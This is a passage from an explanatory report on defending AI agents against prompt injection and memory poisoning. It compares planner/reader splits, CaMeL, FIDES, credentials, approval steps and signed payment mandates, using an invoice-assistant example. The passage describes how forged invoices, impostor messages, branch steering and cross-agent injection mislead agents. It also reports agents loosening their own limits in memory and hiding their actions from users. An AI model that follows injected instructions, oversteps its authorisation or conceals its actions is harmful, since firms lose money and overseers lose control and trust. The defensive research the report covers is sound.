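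The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks from the numbers. "File protection" was another paragraph in the agent's rules, which told the model to show the user any proposed change that could affect future sessions and wait for approval before saving it. Wang and colleagues don't describe anyone giving that approval, so many of the "blocked" updates were probably waiting for an owner to say yes. If so, the real drawback is that the agent asks its owner a lot of questions, which is a serious problem, but the agent can still learn.

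The models also had very little evidence for telling false updates from legitimate ones. Both had the same structure and came through the same channel, and the researchers had designed the false ones to be plausible. An approval step wouldn't fully solve this, because an attacker who can write to the agent as its user can also approve the change, unless the agent asks the owner through a different channel.

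### Would a better guard remove the trade-off?

One possible improvement is to take the decision away from the agent. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) built an auditor that inspects changes to an OpenClaw agent's files after each interaction and reverses the risky ones. The most accurate version, in which three outside models voted on each change, missed only 4% to 5% of the risky changes but also reversed 49% to 61% of the harmless ones. That is better than reversing nearly all of them, but an agent that forgets about half of what its owner tells it would be hard to work with. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user about doubtful changes instead of reversing them.

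Their other main finding is that agents can write dangerous rules into their own files without being attacked, which helps explain why the auditor struggled. For instance, the head of accounts might tell the assistant that it needn't check with her about a particular bill, and the assistant might record that she doesn't want to be asked about any bills.

Xu and colleagues invented 24-turn conversations in which a user asked for everyday help, then scored how far the resulting changes to the agent's memory loosened its limits on permissions, tool use and independent action. With Kimi K2.5, the ordinary conversations scored 4.52, and the most harmful of four versions with an injected instruction scored 4.64. The gap was also small for GPT-5.4, which scored 5.47 and 5.96. The researchers built the conversations around patterns such as the gradual erosion of confirmations, so they aren't a random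 sample of office life. Conversations based on real chat logs scored lower but still produced some risky changes. If a sincere owner and an attacker can leave nearly the same sentence in memory, an auditor can't reliably tell which of them it came from by reading it.

Some filters that judge content do cause far fewer false alarms. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four memory defences on long, ordinary conversations that contained no attacks. A model that screened each message before the agent could save anything from it blocked only 9 of 2,250 messages. Another filter reviewed memories when the agent retrieved them, and withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. Nearly all the withheld memories in a sample were harmless, but the agent's answers did not get measurably worse. Bhowmik didn't test whether either filter stops attacks, so the low false alarm rates could mean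 that the filters are lenient. Ordinary conversations also contain few of the standing instructions that made Wang and colleagues' updates hard to judge.

A more promising approach lets the agent save almost anything but limits the actions each entry can later lead to. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) had ordinary software label each memory with the channel it came from. If the agent summarises a web page in its own words, the summary keeps the page's label. The agent can use the summary to answer questions, but it can't base a payment or another consequential action on it unless two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail or the user authorises that specific action.

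Louck tested this with eight models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 84% of the time when the false entry kept its original source, and 68% when something along the way had disguised it. With the labels, none succeeded, and the agents carried out every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. For comparison, Louck had models judge each memory by its content, at various levels of strictness. The only level that stopped every attack also stopped every legitimate action. At the strictest level that let all legitimate actions through, 25.9% of attacks succeeded.

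So the severe trade-off that Wang and colleagues found comes largely from having a model judge each update by its wording, and isn't inherent to agents that learn. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) also supports this. In its tests, a false memory entry could earn a high trust rating by sounding confident, and ratings based on the source resisted attacks better.

Labels also have drawbacks. In Louck's tests, a legitimate action based on an unconfirmed web page or email always needed the user's authorisation. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise warns that penalising untrusted sources more heavily can exclude legitimate evidence.

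The larger problem is that Louck's software depends on correct labels. Louck assumes that the attacker can't write through the user's channel, but Wang and colleagues' attacker could. The software would have labelled those false entries as the user's words and let the agent act on them. Adding a digital signature to each entry doesn't help. As *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out, a signature shows that an authorised component wrote the entry, not that the entry is true. If the invoice assistant accepts an impostor's claim, it will sign that claim.

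A firm can avoid part of the problem by deciding which facts its agent needs to learn. The invoice assistant should be free to record how long the head of accounts likes her emails to be, but it has no reason to update its owner's name or the list of people who may order payments. These seldom change, so the firm can keep them in a file that the assistant can read but not edit. The file can't protect entries such as a supplier's new bank details, which the assistant must learn and which an attacker would most like to change.

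## How can a deceived agent be kept from doing much harm?

Sooner or later the invoice assistant will act on something an attacker made up, such as a supplier's new bank details, because no model or filter catches every lie. Security engineers therefore assume that somebody will fool the model, and they design the software around it so that a fooled model can do little harm.

Least privilege is one of the design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and engineers still use it. Under this principle, every program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. The invoice assistant doesn't need to delete messages, write to people outside the firm or open the payroll. If the firm withholds those permissions, nobody can get them by deceiving the assistant.

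Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended "separation of privilege", which means requiring two keys to open a lock so that a single deception isn't enough. Engineers later used the similar term "privilege separation" for dividing a program so that the part exposed to outsiders has few permissions. Agent designers now use both ideas.

Least privilege does little to protect the invoice assistant, because its job requires it to read strangers' documents and pay money, and an attacker needs only those two permissions.

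### Two properties out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises giving an agent at most two of three abilities in any one session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

The invoice assistant has all three. The firm could replace it with two agents, one that reads invoices and fills in a table, and one that makes payments from the table without opening an invoice. The split helps only if the table can't carry instructions, because otherwise the paying agent would still be reading text that strangers wrote. For example, the table could be limited to numbers and supplier names from a fixed list.

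The rule is easy to apply and needs no new software, but it guarantees little, since an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. The attack on bunq's banking assistant needed only a stranger's text and access to the customer's account data. The assistant didn't have to send anything out, because its own user was the target.

### Six restricted designs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on today's kind of language model. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, they propose limiting what agents can do. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The table shows their six design patterns.

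| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in retrieved content | Any request the list doesn't cover |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email | Changing the plan after reading something |
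| Map-reduce | A separate, powerless model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document | Tasks that don't divide up this way |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools | Falsify what the reader returns | Plans that depend on the full text of a document |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and readers | Falsify the values that the program handles | Tasks that the planner can't program in advance |
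| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database search | Details of the request that would have improved the reply |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In a naive design, instructions in one malicious file could make the assistant send other files to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. At worst, the assistant sends the malicious file itself to accounts, which an attacker could also achieve with a realistic fake invoice.

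That is a big improvement, but the remaining risk isn't trivial. Whoever sent the October 2026 invoice emails was trying to get an agent to do exactly this.

### A planner that can't read and a reader that can't act

The dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, is the basis of the best-known defences. Suppose the head of accounts asks the invoice assistant to pay the latest bill from the firm's paper supplier. The assistant now consists of two models and some ordinary software, and they work as follows:

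1. The planner receives the request and a description of the tools. It plans to fetch the invoice, have the reader extract the amount and account number, and call the payment tool.
2. The software fetches the invoice and stores it under a name such as "invoice 1". The planner sees only the name.
3. The reader receives the text of the invoice and returns the amount and the account number. It has no tools. The software stores these values under names too.
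4. The software calls the payment tool and fills in the stored values.

Suppose an attacker has added a note to the invoice, supposedly from the chief executive, ordering the assistant to email the payroll to an outside address. Only the reader receives the note. It may treat the note as genuine, but it can't send an email, and the plan contains no step that sends one. The payroll therefore isn't sent, even though nobody has detected the forgery. Role confusion can't affect the planner either, because its input contains no outside text that it could mistake for its owner's words.

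The design does not protect against a false account number. The planner's call to the payment tool was correct, and the account number had to come from the invoice, so if an attacker has changed that number, the software sends the payment to the attacker.

### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, closes this gap by checking values as well as plans. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which describes an extension of CaMeL, explains how it works. The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter that runs the program gives every value two labels, one for the sources it came from and one for who may read it. The labels follow the data, so if the program combines a line from the invoice with a sentence from the user, the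 result is still labeled as coming partly from the invoice.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its input values and their labels, then allows or denies the call. For instance, one of CaMeL's policies allows a password change only if the new password came from the user.

The rule that catches the false account number is one of the examples in *CaMeLoT*. Nikolaou and colleagues write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a program unfolds over time:

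AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means that the statement must hold at every step, whichever path the program takes. The rest means that if a step calls the payment tool, neither the recipient nor the amount may be tainted (derived from an untrusted source). The false account number came from the invoice by way of the reader, so it is tainted and the payment doesn't go through.

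Genuine invoices fail the same test, because their amounts and account numbers are just as tainted. If a firm adopted this rule unchanged, its invoice assistant would never pay any invoices.

Under a more practical rule, the assistant would take the account number from a file of approved suppliers that it can't edit, and the amount from the invoice, up to a limit. But it has to look up the account using the supplier's name on the invoice, and if that name is tainted, the account number would count as tainted too. The rule therefore needs an exception that treats any account number from the approved file as trustworthy, whatever name was used to find it. This is reasonable here because, at worst, a false name would lead the assistant to pay a limited sum to a real supplier who wasn't owed it.

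The table compares the designs, assuming in the first row that the attacker succeeds in deceiving the model.

| Design | Forged note demands the payroll | Forged invoice gives a false account | Genuine invoice, approved account | Genuine invoice, new account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with every permission | Sends it | Pays the attacker | Pays | Pays |
| Planner and reader, no rules about values | Can't send it | Pays the attacker | Pays | Pays |
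| No tainted recipient or amount | Can't send it | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Account from the approved file, amount capped | Can't send it | Pays the real supplier's account | Pays | Pays the old account until somebody updates the file |

The last row is the best of the four, but someone still has to update the file when a supplier really changes banks, and an attacker can try to deceive that person.

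### What does the protection cost?

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark "while maintaining comparable task performance". Researchers who reran CaMeL in 2026 also found that it stopped nearly all the attacks, but they measured much worse task performance.

In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran 97 ordinary tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and CaMeL completed 49. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which are the closest to the invoice assistant's work. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed 37.5% of the ordinary tasks, about half as many as with policies off.

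The teams used different models and had to adapt the software, so none of these figures is a reliable forecast for a particular firm. But they do show two separate reasons that tasks fail. The first is that the planner has to write a correct program for handling data it hasn't seen. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 of the 97 tasks failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. The second is that policies block legitimate work, which caused most of the remaining failures.

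Better models should reduce the first drawback. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured it almost in isolation in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by running CaMeL without any policies. On a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A better model can't help with the second drawback if the policy forbids the task itself.

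Whether CaMeL's protection is worth the lost work depends on how well the model resists attacks unaided. In another test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, which left CaMeL nothing to prevent. But the attacks came from a fixed list, and the researchers warn against treating the result as general robustness. The role-spoofing experiments on Claude Opus 5 are another reason for caution. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of five models.

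### A less rigid planner

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is designed to recover some of the lost usefulness. Like CaMeL, it labels data by how trustworthy it is and who may read it, and hides untrusted text from the planner. But the FIDES planner can choose its steps as it goes, and it can open a hidden document. If it does, the software treats all its later decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions.

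A planner can sometimes avoid this by asking the reader a narrow question, such as whether any of three emails asks for a meeting. The reader can reply only yes or no, so its reply can't contain an injected instruction, and a policy could let the planner act on it. An attacker could still cause the reader to give the wrong answer.

In AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent built on GPT-4o. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded without policies and none succeeded with them. (These counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored wrongly or that the policies allow by design.) Hiding text from the planner therefore stopped most of the attacks, but the guarantee depends on the policies. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

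| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Under the same policies, FIDES did better than the ordinary agent in every setting except travel, where the policies restricted the ordinary agent very little. The loss in banking is large, and much of it is deliberate. Costa and colleagues explain that many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions. The policies exist to prevent this, even though legitimate tasks such as paying an invoice require it.

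In a follow-up, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair because the unprotected agent gets credit for actions that a real product would normally hold until a person approved them. They therefore counted only the AgentDojo tasks that an agent could finish without needing approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that must ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%, and FIDES finished 50.1%. A new version, which tells the planner about the policies so it can plan around them, finished 59.1%.

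This is a good argument for firms that would otherwise have someone approve everything, but it won't persuade a firm that already lets its agent act alone and has not yet had an accident.

### Who writes the rules?

The guarantees hold only if people write the policies and labels correctly. AgentDojo has only four small simulated settings, but CaMeL needed 28 security policies for the tools that change something in them. CaMeL's developers also had to decide how far to trust the output of 46 tools that only read data. A real office has more tools, and the right level of trust can differ from one item to the next. For example, a calendar entry may be trustworthy if the user wrote it but not if a visitor did.

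The tracking software can also have flaws. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss information that a program reveals by skipping a step. Suppose a program changes a marker from "yes" to "no" only when an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that step, and CaMeL doesn't label the marker as secret even though the unchanged "yes" reveals that the balance is high. They built a small programming language with computer-checked proofs that rule out leaks of this kind. Their agent, written in that language, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on.

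Another limit is that a CaMeL policy examines one tool call at a time, so it can't easily express rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before a payment or requiring the assistant to eventually close every query it opens. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan against such rules before any tool runs. If the plan could break a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planner how and prompts it for a corrected version.

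Nikolaou and colleagues tested this on an imaginary team that responds to computer break-ins. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans the researchers had written, whereas a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one that used an untrusted value. In another test, a user told the agent to skip the approval, saying that a colleague had phoned with a suspicion about a computer and that time was short. The planner wrote a plan that skipped it, and CaMeLoT rejected the plan.

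That request resembles an impostor's urgent message, and the rule worked without anyone establishing whether the story was true, because a rule about order applies to whoever is asking. CaMeL's usual policies don't offer this protection because they treat anything in the user's message as trusted.

### Attacks that fit the plan

Garby and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack by whether the attack could fit into a sensible plan. In 97, the attack needed a tool call that such a plan would never contain, as when the user wants a summary of recent transactions and the attacker wants a transfer. Separating the planner from the reader generally stops these attacks without any policies. In the other 47, the plan already contains the calls the attacker needs, as is always the case when the attack is a false account number on an invoice.

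Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' own agent were also in this group. The user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file listed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers had found the same case and excluded it from the attacks they meant to stop. The labels correctly show that the payment details came from the file, but they can't show whether those details are genuine. Software can either refuse every payment based on such a file or let some forgeries through.

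A planner can undo the separation while carrying out the user's request. In one of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies off, CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a program that had a branch for each tool and used the file's contents to choose among them. This gave control back to whoever wrote the file, and two attacks succeeded.

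Less extreme versions of this problem are harder to avoid. Suppose the invoice plan is to pay urgent bills today and queue the rest for the head of accounts. Every step is legitimate, but a forged note from the chief executive can make a bill look urgent, so the agent pays it today instead of queuing it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering" and finds that agents operating a computer through its screen remain vulnerable to it even with additional defences. These agents kept at most 57% of their usual performance under the split design.

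An injection can also alter text that the agent was already planning to send. If an assistant has to email the chief executive a summary of a supplier's letter, the supplier may be able to change the summary, though not the recipient.

### When one agent instructs another

Dividing the work among several agents can reintroduce the vulnerability that the planner and reader were supposed to remove. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One searched a database, one sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

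The first two agents, the database agent and the coordinator, kept this text away from their planners. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added a step that sent the email. Each agent had followed the rules, but passing the request between them led a stranger's words to be treated as the user's. Bankrbot made a similar mistake when it treated Grok's reply to a stranger as an order from the wallet's owner.

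The remedy is to give agents separate channels for sending each other instructions and data. The software blocks any instruction that contains material from a tool's output, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's planner. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when it protected each agent separately, and never with the two channels. Adding the channels lowered completion rates on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. Although 0.2% is low, all of those attacks had crossed from one agent to another, and an attacker who knew about the gap could aim for it.

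### Permissions that don't depend on words

CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user's messages come from the user. If an impostor reaches the invoice assistant in a private channel and passes for the head of accounts, as happened to Ash, the planner will write a plan for the impostor and treat the impostor's account number as trusted.

A firm can limit the harm a deceived agent does by having the payment tool check a credential, which is data that proves authority to other software. Many agents hold one permanent credential that covers everything any user might ask for. A safer system would issue a new one when the head of accounts logs in and asks for the week's bills to be paid. The credential would name her and the assistant, allow payments to approved suppliers up to a set amount, and expire after an hour. An impostor who writes exactly as she does still wouldn't have it. The software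 can attach it to the payment call without showing it to the model, so it stays secret even if the agent reveals its whole conversation.

This also limits the damage from a false memory. Even if the assistant's notes list a stranger as deputy to the head of accounts, the login system has no record of such a deputy and won't issue a credential.

The same method can prevent the confused deputy problem when several people share an agent. If a colleague asks the assistant for a thread about salaries that she isn't allowed to read, the assistant should make the request with the colleague's access rights, so the mail system will deny it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend something similar for customer-service chatbots. Customers could supply their own login details when the chatbot tries to process a return, or the system could block access to other customers' data for the whole session.

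Limiting an agent to the requester's rights does little against injections. If an assistant reads a malicious invoice while working for the head of accounts, the injected instruction runs with her rights, which are probably broader than most people's. The agent's credential therefore has to be tied to the requester and also grant less than her full rights.

An agent that delegates work to another agent should pass on only part of its authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes enforcing such limits with infrastructure outside the model. One of its tests inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already been deceived, so the result depended mainly on whether the surrounding software blocked the call. Defences of this kind should be tested this way more often, because a model that happens to resist the attack can make weak software look effective.

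Standards for agent identity and access are at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposed a project to work out how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents, including how to identify an agent, limit its access and connect its actions to the person it works for. NIST asked for comments on the paper, which imposed no requirements.

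An ideal credential could prove to the invoice assistant that the head of accounts asked for the week's bills to be paid, but not that a new account number on one of them belongs to the supplier.

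## When should a person have to confirm an action?

A confirmation step makes an action wait for approval by a person or a separate check. It gives the head of accounts a chance to phone the supplier and check a new account number before the money leaves. But a badly designed step gives very little protection. Suppose the assistant believes a forged bill and asks her in the chat whether to pay the paper supplier as usual. She agrees, and the money goes to the attacker.

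### What a confirmation step has to do

Ordinary software should decide when a person must confirm an action, because an assistant deceived by a forged bill has no reason to ask. Developers also train models to recognise when to ask. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked first in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in 100% of those that involved completing a financial transaction. But these tests covered the agent's own mistakes, not attempts to deceive it. In the 2026 office tests, OpenAI's instructions on when to ask reduced unauthorised payments without eliminating them. They did not reduce data leaks by GPT-6 Astra, which happened 4.3% of the time without the instructions and 4.5% with them.

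OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a trigger for confirmation outside the model. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox enforced by the operating system, with network access off by default, and an approval policy that controls when the agent must stop and ask. The invoice assistant's payment tool could similarly hold every payment to an account that isn't on the approved list, regardless of how the assistant assesses the bill.

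The confirmation screen should show the real action instead of the assistant's description of it. A deceived assistant will describe a fraudulent payment as routine, and many attackers in the Arena contest also got agents to hide their own actions. The payment tool should therefore fill in the screen with the account holder, account number and amount of the payment it is about to make. The screen should also show what has changed, since few people know a supplier's account number by heart. A warning that the firm has paid this supplier for three years, but never to this account, is easy to understand.

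For email, the confirmation screen should show the recipient's full address and any attachments. Code is harder to confirm because the person approving it may not understand the exact command.

The request also has to reach the owner through a channel that the attacker doesn't control. If the assistant asks for approval in the private chat where an impostor is posing as the head of accounts, the impostor will approve the request. Email is a poor choice because the assistant can send email. The bank's app on the owner's registered phone would be much better. When she checks the new account number, she should call the supplier on a number the firm already has, not the one on the bill.

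Finally, the approval should cover only the action shown on the screen. If someone approves $4,000 to one account, the payment tool should allow one payment of that amount to that account, and ask again if anything changes. Similarly, when a Codex user overrides a blocked action, the approval covers only that exact action, for one retry in the same context, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

### Do people read what they approve?

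Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic takes such high rates as a sign that many people click without reading, but a careful person would also approve nearly all requests, because most are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which isn't subject to boredom, approves 99.1%.

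Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated check that Anthropic was considering as a replacement blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused.

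Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they review more requests. But fatigue can explain only part of the problem, since testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The experiment has obvious weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than an accountant handling the firm's money. But they also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Reading a command is also quite different from checking a payment, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how many forged bills the head of accounts would catch.

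Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

Frequent requests also lead people to switch the protection off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the same habits among OpenAI's staff, a sizeable minority of whom had allowed every command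 that began with "python".

To hold people's attention, OpenAI gave its 2025 ChatGPT agent a Watch Mode, which paused the agent on sensitive sites such as email and banking when the user became inactive or left the conversation. This can keep people at the screen, but it can't ensure that they read what's on it.

### Letting a second model decide

OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer a second model that makes most of these decisions. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans in August. In October, it announced that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps.

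In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without any check, because the user can undo such edits. A classifier examines riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions flagged in that first step. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned, so a deceived agent can't pass on its mistaken reasons. The classifier also treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

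The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. With the invoice assistant, it would receive a request to pay the week's bills and a payment to some account, but not the bill or the supplier's usual account number. OpenAI's reviewer receives relevant tool results and can look things up, though it rarely does. It could compare the two account numbers, but it also has to read text that outsiders wrote.

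The table shows the error rates that the companies have published. They used different tests, so the table doesn't rank the two products.

| Check | Test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Blocked harmless actions, in 10,000 real ones | 0.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Missed real actions that went beyond the user's wishes, in 52 cases | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Missed invented attempts to send data out, in 1,000 cases | 5.7% |
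| Codex Auto-review | Missed invented actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Missed invented prompt injections, in three main categories | 0.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Missed invented prompt injections, in all categories | 9.8% |

The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Identity attacks raise the same question of what the owner authorised, so this weakness is worrying. Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the extra misses in the last row too minor to matter.

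A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much these checks add. Trajectory Labs ran 720 injection attempts on each model through a browser. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection. Auto-review made a bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the attacks' success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

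The main benefit of auto-review is that people get far fewer approval requests. In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720 and denies 7. Codex finds a safer alternative for 4 of the denied actions and asks the user about the other 3. With manual approval, the user would have to answer all 720 requests.

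Neither company presents its check as a guarantee. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies need more than a click in an app, because the merchant and the bank have to know that the owner approved a purchase. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards, argues that today's payment systems offer limited support for "verifiable evidence of user intent". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, records what the user authorised in a digitally signed mandate. The FIDO Alliance has taken over the work of standardising AP2.

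AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so everyone should treat every agent as a potential attacker. The user therefore approves purchases on a Trusted Surface, a screen that no language model controls. It could be part of a banking app or a phone's operating system.

In AP2, a user who is present approves two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the purchase, and the Payment Mandate names the payee, the amount and the card or account to charge. UCP (the Universal Commerce Protocol), a shopping standard that works with AP2, describes the first as protection for the business and the second as protection for the funds. Both contain the same hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the merchant's signed checkout. Changing the price or the goods would change the hash, so the approval can't carry over to another purchase.

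AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* gives each party its own checks, which ordinary software has to carry out:

| Who checks | What they verify |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The Checkout Mandate is valid, matches the checkout that the merchant signed, and respects the user's limits |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | The Payment Mandate is valid and respects the user's limits, before the provider releases the means to pay |
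| Merchant's payment processor | The means of payment covers this particular checkout |

If the user won't be present, they can sign limits in advance. The head of accounts might allow payments to three named suppliers during December, up to $2,000 each time and $5,000 in total. The assistant then signs each payment with its own key, and the other parties check that the payment is within her limits. Even a deceived assistant could spend at most $5,000, and only with those suppliers. A merchant that is unsure about a purchase can also require the user to come back and confirm it.

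A mandate proves what the user approved, but not why. If a forged email convinces the head of accounts that the firm owes money to a new supplier, and she approves that supplier's properly signed checkout, her approval is genuine and every check passes. The record could count against her in a dispute, because it shows that she saw the details and agreed. AP2 leaves the rules for settling disputes to others.

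Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about deceived agents in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026). The signatures protect a transaction's details once they are signed, but not the messages and search results that shaped them. A party that enforces the user's limits also cannot tell whether those limits express what the user wanted. The agent drafts the limits, so the user has to read them carefully on the Trusted Surface. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 and built their own, so nobody yet knows how carefully people read mandates in practice.

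Valid signatures also don't guarantee that a whole transaction makes sense. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a theorem prover to examine AP2 and three similar protocols. They found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies, in which individually valid steps could produce an outcome that didn't match what the user had authorised, paid for or received. They trust a wallet only for the terms it explicitly authenticates. By that standard, if a firm cares which account receives a payment, the signed terms have to include the account.

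### Choosing which actions need approval

A firm can choose which actions need approval by asking whether it could undo the action, how much money is at stake, whether the recipient is new, and who made the request. The table applies these criteria to the invoice assistant.

| Criterion | The assistant can act alone | The head of accounts must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Scheduling a payment that she can still cancel | Sending money immediately |
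| Amount | Within limits for each payment and for the week | Above either limit |
| Recipient | An account on the approved list | A new account or changed bank details |
| Source | Her own logged-in request | A request in an email, a bill or the assistant's notes |

A payment should need confirmation if it meets any condition in the last column. The last row doesn't apply to an ordinary bill from an approved supplier, because her instruction to pay the week's bills already covers it.

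A new recipient is probably the most useful warning sign for payments. Most diverted payments have to go to an account the firm hasn't used before, and suppliers seldom change banks, so requiring confirmation for new accounts catches a lot of fraud with few interruptions. Similarly, OpenAI's network policy for its own use of Codex allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

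The amount of a payment is a weaker sign of fraud because many frauds are the size of an ordinary bill. A weekly spending limit is still useful, since several small mistakes can cost as much as one large one.

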